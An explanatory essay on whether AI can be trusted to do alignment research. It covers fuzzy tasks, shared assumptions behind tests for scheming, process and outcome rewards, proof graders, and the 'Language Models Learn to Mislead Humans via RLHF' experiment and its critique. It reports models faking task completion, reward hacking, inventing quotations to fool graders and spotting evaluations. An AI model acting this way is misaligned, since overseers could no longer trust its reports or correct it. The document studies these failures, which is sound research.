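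Some alignment researchers call plausible but poor research "slop". It is harder to deal with than slop in the everyday sense, because the people who ordered the research can't tell it from good work. Everyday slop is careless AI output that readers recognise at a glance, so it wastes time but rarely misleads an expert.

### Tasks that people judge badly

The argument depends on a distinction Bowkis and colleagues draw between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge: nearly everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though few could write down the exact criteria. Human feedback can train a model well on tasks like this, and Bowkis and colleagues include ordinary writing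 among them.

A task is hard to supervise only if it is fuzzy and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. People misjudge many arithmetic problems, but an answer key corrects their mistakes. If graders of a fuzzy task made only random mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them.

The paper's example of systematic misjudgement is the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. A model trained in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists would have learned to write confidently about the aether.

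Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research contains many tasks that are hard to supervise, because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. Work on making AI more capable is easier in this respect, since developers can run a benchmark, adjust the training and run it again. Combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort are also hard to supervise, according to the paper.

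At first, people would make most of these judgements, such as setting the targets and deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. Later, agents would propose new research programmes and write more of the safety assessments, while people acted rather like a body that funds research and evaluates the results.

### Why reviewers might miss more

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give one reason the agents' errors would be harder to find. They say that training makes AI research more optimised for human approval than human research is, and that this concentrates the AI research's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

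Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is a test. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check the file name. But the error is obvious to anyone who looks at the name, and a reviewer who has seen it once can look for it every time. The paper's subtler version is more worrying. Models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from small clues, so they might also recognize a test from details that people wouldn't examine at all.

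Some arguments may be beyond human reviewers. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that an agent has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers then couldn't confirm the argument or find the mistake in it. This is the most speculative part of the case. Reviewers could also be cautious and reject any argument that people can't follow, though they would lose some good ones.

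Agents can write papers much faster than people can read them, and reviewers under pressure check less. Errors also spread from one project to another. At present, people usually invent the measures of success and agents try to improve their scores on them. Once agents invent the measures too, Bowkis and colleagues expect some to contain flaws that are hard to spot, and every later project that optimises for a flawed measure will inherit the flaw.

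### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound, people or agents may combine the pieces badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory undermines all of them.

The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is scheming, and each of the ten papers reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the agent passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

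Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. The calculation becomes:

P(ten passes | scheming) = 0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201

P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.5 × 0.201) / (0.5 × 0.201 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

The true risk is 17 per cent, about 170 times the first estimate, although no individual test result is false. Another ninety papers of the same kind wouldn't change that, because they would all depend on the same uncertain theory. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the theory, or a direct test of it, could reduce the risk further.

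Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents may also share weights, training data and a reward model, and so have the reward model's biases in common. Researchers can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but may not notice a shared blind spot until it matters. Feedback on individual papers doesn't help much, because a grader could judge each of the ten papers correctly and still approve a badly mistaken total.

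### Why another attempt may not help

Science has survived a great deal of bad judgement because researchers test ideas, build on them and discover which ones fail. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but say that this process works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. Alignment research has the additional problem that an overly optimistic safety assessment leads a company to deploy the AI system, so people may discover the mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

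Researchers can still learn from repeated attempts on weaker systems, where mistakes do little harm. According to the paper, people can currently catch much of models' misbehaviour because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. Methods that pass tests on weaker systems may stop working on systems more capable than people. The plan relies on small steps between generations of agents. If the steps are small, lessons from one generation should often apply to the next, but a sudden jump in ability would make those lessons much less useful.

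Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers can't train agents for these tasks by direct human feedback alone. They see two main alternatives, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to judge and rely on the skill carrying over. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the parts may still be fuzzy, and existing methods don't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

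### How far the argument goes

Bowkis and colleagues thank Leike for reviewing their paper, and in it they in effect answer his earlier remark that most small judgement calls don't matter much. They give the example of agents that search for misbehaviour in another model. These agents must choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to build, how to interpret the results and how to present them. Each choice may be minor, but together they determine what a human reviewer sees. Leike could still be right that most of them don't matter, but a reviewer needs a way to tell which ones do.

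The comparison with human researchers is less secure. People also write papers to win the approval of reviewers and funders, and they spend whole careers learning what those readers like. Training probably applies more pressure than a career does, because it adjusts a model over a great many judged outputs. But much of that training now uses mechanical checks or AI judges instead of people, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly human approval shapes the agents that do research. It concludes only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

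The evidence from current models supports only part of the claim. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reports having completed such a task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models sometimes fake success when they cannot succeed honestly, which fits the hard case in the calculation above. But the developers could count these incidents because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors that reviewers miss, and they acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

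To measure undetected errors, researchers need tasks on which the graders are fallible but someone else knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts grade work that experts can judge reliably, or using finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the model's training data. Either would supply the gold labels needed to tell whether a real task more closely resembles the first table or the second.

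## The case for grading steps and checking results by machine

In the examples so far, graders approve or reject an answer as a whole. Some researchers think models should not be rewarded for this approval. They would instead have people judge each step of an argument separately, or have a machine check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, favours machine checks. It says that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation, unlock a model's reasoning.

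A person who grades every step may still approve a bad one that reads well, while checking only the final answer against an answer key doesn't test the reasoning behind it.

### Labelling each step

Suppose a cinema has 12 rows of 8 seats, and 15 of the seats are out of use. How many people can sit down? Here are three solutions a model might write:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Reward for the answer | Verdict on each step |
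|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | 1 | right, right |
| Y | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 15 = 81 | 1 | wrong, wrong |
| Z | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 71 | 0 | right, wrong |

In solution Y, the first mistake adds two and the second subtracts two, so the final answer is right. Outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, reinforces Y as strongly as X. It also penalises the whole of Z, including the correct multiplication. Process supervision penalises both steps of Y but only the second step of Z.

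People can't label every step a model writes during training, so they label a sample, and developers train a process reward model on those labels. The process reward model estimates the probability that each step in a new solution is correct. Developers can multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with six steps at 0.98 each scores 0.89, and if one step drops to 0.60, the score falls to 0.54.

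Multiplying the step scores also penalises length. A sound forty-step argument that scores 0.98 on each step gets only 0.45 overall, less than the six-step argument with the doubtful step. Using the lowest step score instead would put the long argument ahead, 0.98 to 0.60, but would ignore how small risks add up over many steps. So even with accurate step scores, developers have to decide how to compare a long, careful argument with a short one.

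### The first experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers treated all earlier steps as correct and everything from the mistake onwards as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

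They then measured how often each model's answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In every version below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, vote picks | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only, reward model picks | 16.6% | 12.4% |
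| Reward model fitted to final answers, used in training and to pick | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| The same, after imitating human-written solutions | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model fitted to step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first row supports the case against outcome supervision, because a fifth of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. But the third version did much better without step labels, and the only worked solutions it saw were five in its prompt. Its reward model was trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its predictions agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels. Perhaps the easiest way to predict whether the answer to a school problem is right is to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

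Human step labels added little in this experiment once the model had imitated human-written solutions. The annotators also disagreed with each other, so the smaller differences in the last column mean little. The 12.4 per cent in the second row becomes 2 per cent if both annotators have to find a mistake, and 23 per cent if one is enough.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and collected about 800,000 step labels from people. When their process reward model picked the best of many solutions to each test problem, the chosen solution had the right answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. They also made each label more useful by showing annotators wrong solutions that the current reward model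 rated highly, so that people could correct it on plausible errors. But they judged success by final answers, so the 78 per cent doesn't show how many of the chosen arguments were valid.

People supply far fewer of the step labels in more recent published work. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how researchers scaled up the method with automated rollouts. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times and counts how often the model reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the last step of the partial solution gets 0.75. This takes little human labor, but it brings back some of the weakness of outcome supervision. A model that usually corrects its slips would often reach the right answer, 81, even after writing "12 × 8 = 98", so the wrong step would earn a good label.

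Other researchers take step labels from formal verification tools, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). *BioPRM* (2026) extends step-by-step checking to laboratory protocols in biology. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Over-optimisation can also occur when steps are graded instead of whole answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly against a process reward model can learn to exploit the model's quirks without reasoning any better.

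### Rewarding only what a program can check

DeepSeek decided against learned graders for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. It trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on verifiable rewards. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and the mechanical check gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. (A second reward, for setting the reasoning apart from the answer in the required format, is left out here.) The training procedure then compares each attempt with the group:

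advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of attempts with positive advantages more likely and that of the others less likely. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

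On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Researchers dispute whether such training adds abilities or brings out ones the base model already had. Training also moved the model far from its starting point, because DeepSeek set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

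A neat layout doesn't affect the verdict of a program that compares answers with an answer key. The program would reject both wrong answers to the question about the shop's prices, as long as the key is right.

People still do much of the work behind these checks. R1's training set included 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them synthetic. Some contest websites don't publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek ran existing solutions against these tests, using correct solutions to remove invalid tests and faulty solutions to select tests that exposed errors. The quality of the automatic check therefore depended partly on programs already marked right or wrong.

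The checks also differ in how well they show that an answer is correct. The multiple-choice questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would earn full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A test suite can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

DeepSeek brought human judgement back in later stages. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so annotators rewrote examples of it in a natural, conversational style to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek used its reward models for general preference only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

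### Right answers and invalid arguments

If outcome rewards teach sound reasoning, models trained on them should be good at writing proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Proof or Bluff?*, using the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems all require proofs. Eleven reasoning models attempted each problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of seven, two to each problem. The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent, and seven of the eleven scored below 5 per cent. At the time, leading models were doing about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for numerical answers.

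Many of the mistakes were habits that training does not penalize when it rewards only the final answer. Models asserted that a pattern in a few small cases always held, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. In a contest that asks for a number, a correct guess from small cases earns full marks. One problem asked for all positive whole numbers k that make a certain expression an integer. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single answer in a marked box.

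Human competitors usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their answers as correct. The exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3, which reported that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

The olympiad problems are harder than most questions with numerical answers, so low marks for proofs don't by themselves show that the models reached their earlier right answers through invalid arguments. Uesato and colleagues directly measured how often models reach right answers that way, but only on school problems and with much older models.

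Models have since become far better at proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from researchers at the same two institutions, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 olympiad. A jury of models marked the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. Outcome rewards did not prevent later models from learning to write valid olympiad proofs, whatever their effect on models in early 2025, although the score doesn't show which part of GPT-5.5's training produced the improvement. The same researchers found that models still frequently claim to prove false statements. This might be partly because contest problems ask for proofs of true statements, so training on them would rarely reward a model for objecting to the question.

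A faulty check can also teach a model to write out reasoning it did not use to reach its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted defects in the training of two small models. In one version, the number of each mathematics question was also its answer. In another, the checking program accepted the right answer and any answer divisible by five. The models learned to exploit these defects and earned more reward than models trained with sound checks, but still wrote seemingly coherent reasoning. When the researchers removed the clue from the question numbers, performance collapsed.

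Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to read the reasoning and identify the shortcuts. Its score combined the share of shortcuts it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, with 1 being perfect. In these two versions it scored about 0.6 on mathematics and between 0.2 and 0.5 on code. A method that measured how early the model settled on its answer scored about 0.9 on mathematics. The experiment shows that a flawed mechanical check can produce the same plausible reasoning that critics expect from human approval. It doesn't show how common such flaws are in real training, because the researchers put them there on purpose.

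### Training a model to grade proofs

Developers who want to reward proofs need a grader that can assess them, and models not trained for grading were poor at this in 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, human judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini itself gave them 19.5, even though it had a marking scheme and a correct solution. The newer o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured models made by OpenAI.

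Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from a mathematics website, had a model write proofs and asked experts to score a sample of them against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The grader reads a proof, lists any issues and gives a score. Apart from a check on the format of its output, its reward is 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|.

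This is outcome supervision applied to the grader, and it has the same weakness. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. So the researchers had experts rate the grader's critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the critiques' average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself assigned those scores.

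The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also has to assess its own proof, and its reward, again apart from format, is:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × critique rating

If the grader finds a fatal error in a proof, the model gets 0.24 for admitting the error in a good critique and 0 for claiming the proof is perfect. If the proof has minor errors, the model gets 0.62 for admitting them and at most 0.50 for claiming perfection. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

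The incentive reverses when the grader misses a fatal error. The grader then gives the proof a score of 1, so a model that claims its proof is perfect can earn the full reward, while one that honestly scores it 0 gets only 0.76. Alex, in Cotra's example set in the 1400s, faced the same choice between honesty and a higher reward. How far this reward encourages honesty depends on how often the grader is right.

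Shao and colleagues also reduced the need for human labelling. Experts were slow to find subtle errors in hard proofs, so the grader wrote many independent critiques of each proof and the meta-verifier checked the errors they reported. A proof got a low score if enough critiques found a confirmed error, and the top score of 1 if none did. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. It relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. But if none of the critiques identifies a proof's flaws, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

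Experts judged that the finished system's best proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

At Nvidia, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward design in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* but dropped the part for self-assessment. They trained on problems that their model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by another model. This avoids most groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if it judged the proof complete and correct all 16 times it checked.

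The system entered the 2026 IMO officially and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own graders, and later a separate jury of models, put the total at about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the gap to a blind spot that the model graders share. If they are right, collecting more verdicts from similar models won't help, for the same reason that extra human graders don't help on trap tasks.

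An error of two points out of 42 is small compared with o3-mini's, and the graders were still useful on one of those two problems. When the researchers continued the search after the deadline, the system found another solution, which its grader ranked above the submitted one. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave the new solution four points out of seven.

### Rubrics, formal proofs and open questions

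Rubrics can extend this kind of grading to subjects without answer keys. A rubric for an argument that a new bridge will relieve a town's traffic might have one item on whether the argument counts each group of drivers only once and another on whether it includes an estimate of traffic without the bridge. A model grades each item, and the marks add up to a reward. A grader that would approve a smoothly written argument as a whole is more likely to notice double counting when a rubric item covers it.

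But a rubric can only list specific mistakes that somebody foresaw. A general item such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence" has to cover the rest, and to mark it the grader must go back to judging the argument as a whole. Models can also write the criteria. In Nvidia's system, the judge model that made the final choice had to work out which milestones a complete proof needed, then award points for reaching them. This saves human effort, but the criteria may reflect the model's misunderstandings.

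Formal proofs remove the doubt about individual steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a precise language and a program checks that every step follows. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise the grading of proofs in ordinary language. But formal proofs are much harder for models to write. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models can't yet use Lean reliably on difficult research-level problems and that some systems built for the task cost more than $50 per problem.

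A correct formal proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. For example, a hospital might want proof that its booking software never puts two operations in the same room at once. Suppose an engineer formalises this as "no two bookings for a room have the same start time". Lean could verify a proof of that statement, and the software could still book a two-hour operation at 9:00 and a second operation in the same room at 9:30. To find the mistake, a person has to compare the formal statement with what the hospital wanted, which is an informal judgement.

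Many research questions, such as which project to pursue next year, have no mechanical check. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges a similar limit for tasks such as writing, where reliable rewards are hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Developers may hope that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to the rest, but that would need separate evidence.

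## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

To test whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice, researchers need tasks where the right answers are known but hurried graders make errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two such tasks and had people judge a model's answers from before and after training. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2025, and it became the best-known experiment on the question. In December 2025, three researchers who had re-run part of the experiment argued that flaws in the training code explained much of the result.

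### The experiment

The first task was reading comprehension, using questions from the QuALITY dataset about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

The second task was programming, with problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

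The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. They first trained the models to imitate human work, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading they tried two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

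For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate the graders. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The gold label, which records whether a program is actually correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

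After the model was trained, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and few people could read nearly 4,000 words in that time. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

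| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. This rules out the harmless explanation in the earlier numerical example, where the false positive rate rose because training had turned most of the obvious errors into right answers. Wen and colleagues also calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they were comparing wrong answers to the same questions.

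The graders were poor judges of the reading task from the start. Before the model was trained, they gave the wrong verdict about 42 per cent of the time, so they only just met the optimists' condition that graders do better than chance, which is 50 per cent. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

Error rates rose for most graders, not just a gullible few: 71 and 76 per cent of them in the two reading setups and 90 per cent in programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because it depends on ten people and its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

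### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals. The untrained model's answer was a loose argument that publishers would have more to spend. The trained model's answer included what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and dollar amounts. A grader wrote "Agree!" and thought the statistics showed that the answer was correct.

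The untrained model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it defended the same option throughout. Consistency is normally a good quality in an argument, but here it removed one of the few signs of a wrong answer that a reader could spot in three minutes.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic. Graders who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own three to five tests, and these programs could pass them all. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, graders missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the full test suite, but caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

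Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that the errors became convincing because of the imperfect rewards, not because of reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, the control model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and graders often marked themselves unsure. The model had been rewarded only for picking the right option, not for explaining its choice.

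One further test gives some reason to doubt that the model knows the truth and hides it, as the word "mislead" in the paper's title may suggest. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect incorrect programs. An earlier probe of this kind was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a hidden signal. The new probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. Perhaps nothing inside that model distinguished its failures from its successes, although a better probe might have found something.

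### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They posted the critique on the online forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and ICLR's 2026 blog track later published it. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

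They first re-ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, and again the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen's team had released chose B 88.5 per cent of the time, which the team had not known. A model that always chooses the same letter can be right about half the time without reading anything.

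The code cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6 per cent of training questions and 86.4 per cent of validation questions. These are a model's estimates, but they are probably roughly right, because GPT-4o answered more than nine in ten questions correctly when given the full story.

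The reward models had even less information, because they never received the story. They scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself. Suppose a question asks why a captain lies to his crew in the final chapter. The model in training has seen only the opening page, so it has to make up anything it writes about that chapter. A reward model without the story cannot tell an invented quotation from a real one, and will give a higher score to whichever sounds better.

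Chandna and colleagues complain that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention either limitation. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive a fragment, so a reader could hardly have discovered the problem from the table. Wen and colleagues had presented their training as a standard pipeline, in contrast to earlier studies that used "non-standard engineering practices" to induce misleading behaviour. The critics think most developers would treat the missing text as a major bug.

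### The re-run with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion weights. They also asked the policy to reason before answering rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new prompts describe a program that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, so part of the improved signal came from a mechanical check.

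| Run | Story | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | about 52% → 50% |
| Re-run, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Re-run with the cuts restored | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | stayed near chance |

The middle row supports the optimists. When a reward model built on general human preferences could see the text, it helped a small model become much better at answering questions about that text. The critics' appendix gives the same improvement as 36 to 70 per cent. Guessing between two options should be right half the time, so the 36 per cent probably includes answers that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish answers within the limit. But 72 per cent is well above guessing, so better formatting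 alone can't explain it.

In the last row, Chandna and colleagues used the newer model and prompts but cut the text as in the original study. They expected accuracy to fall to about chance and the reward hacking to return. Accuracy fell as predicted, but the reward hacking did not return. The cuts alone therefore can't explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. Either the change of model or the change of prompts was enough to remove it. They didn't test these separately, and they argue that either explanation would make the original finding fragile.

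The critics count a result as reward hacking only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. But a model that is already guessing between two options can't become much less accurate, and even in the original experiment accuracy fell by only about two points. If the reward rose in the last run while accuracy stayed near chance, the model may still have learned to sound more convincing without becoming more correct, which is what Wen and colleagues meant by misleading. Settling this would have required human graders, which the critics did not have.

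The researchers re-ran only one of the three setups. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They argue that the task-specific version must have the same fault because its reward model also lacked the story, which is plausible but untested.

In the programming setup, about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit and lost their endings. The model's programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, though they didn't repeat the training.

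### The original team's reply

The LessWrong version of the critique includes a response from Wen's team. They say they deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate imperfect supervision and see whether the model would come to deceive human graders, and that they never prompted, trained or rewarded it to deceive anyone. They now call the study a "model organism", a term for a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. That description is hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on standard practice. The team accepts that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

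They reply that cutting long texts, as happened to the stories, is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts even if OpenAI and Anthropic have it. That may be true, but such a company could still remove questions whose answers had been cut, or use shorter passages. On the other hand, developers do train models on problems that are too hard for the models, and a model that cannot find the right answer is in much the same position as one that was not given the relevant page.

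Wen and colleagues' other argument is stronger. They kept the passage from the reward model because real graders in a hurry can't check every claim against a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that in the earlier debate experiments that inspired this design, judges who couldn't read the full text had a tool for verifying quotations. But the human graders in Wen's experiment had the passage and could have searched it for a suspicious quotation. With three minutes to check, they still approved 70 per cent of the wrong answers in the general-reward setup, so arguments the model had learned to write for a reader without the passage also worked on people who had it.

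### How much of the result stands

People who were paid to judge accurately approved wrong answers more often after the AI was trained on approval than before. Nobody disputes that result, but there is disagreement about what caused it and whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

On the reading task, the model seems to have learned to be convincing when it rarely had the information it needed to answer and the reward could not verify its answers. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this hard case, which pessimists worry about, can occur with real readers. It is weak evidence about models that have the information they need, and it does not show that the 24-point rises are typical of RLHF.

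The control trained on correct answers became more accurate, which suggests that the critics go too far in saying the policy had no real option except persuasion. If the control trained on the same shortened stories, as seems likely, something in the data still rewarded getting the answer right. It may have been the one question in eight that the shortened stories did answer, or a pattern in the wording of the options.

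The programming result holds up better, but it shows something narrower. The model was trained to pass two simple tests, not directly on human approval, and people who write simple tests were then easier to fool. Any incomplete test suite has this weakness, and the result also shows that human checking has the same gaps.

The critics' re-run, for its part, measures accuracy and not how convincing the remaining errors are. A rough calculation shows why both matter. In the original general-reward setup, about 48 answers in 100 were wrong before training and graders approved 46.7 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes about 22 approved errors. After training, about 50 were wrong and graders approved 70.2 per cent of them, or 35. In the re-run only 28 were wrong after training. Graders would have to approve about 80 per cent of those for people to end up with more approved errors than the original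 starting model gave them. (The false positive rates come only from questions the model got wrong both times, so the true totals may differ.)

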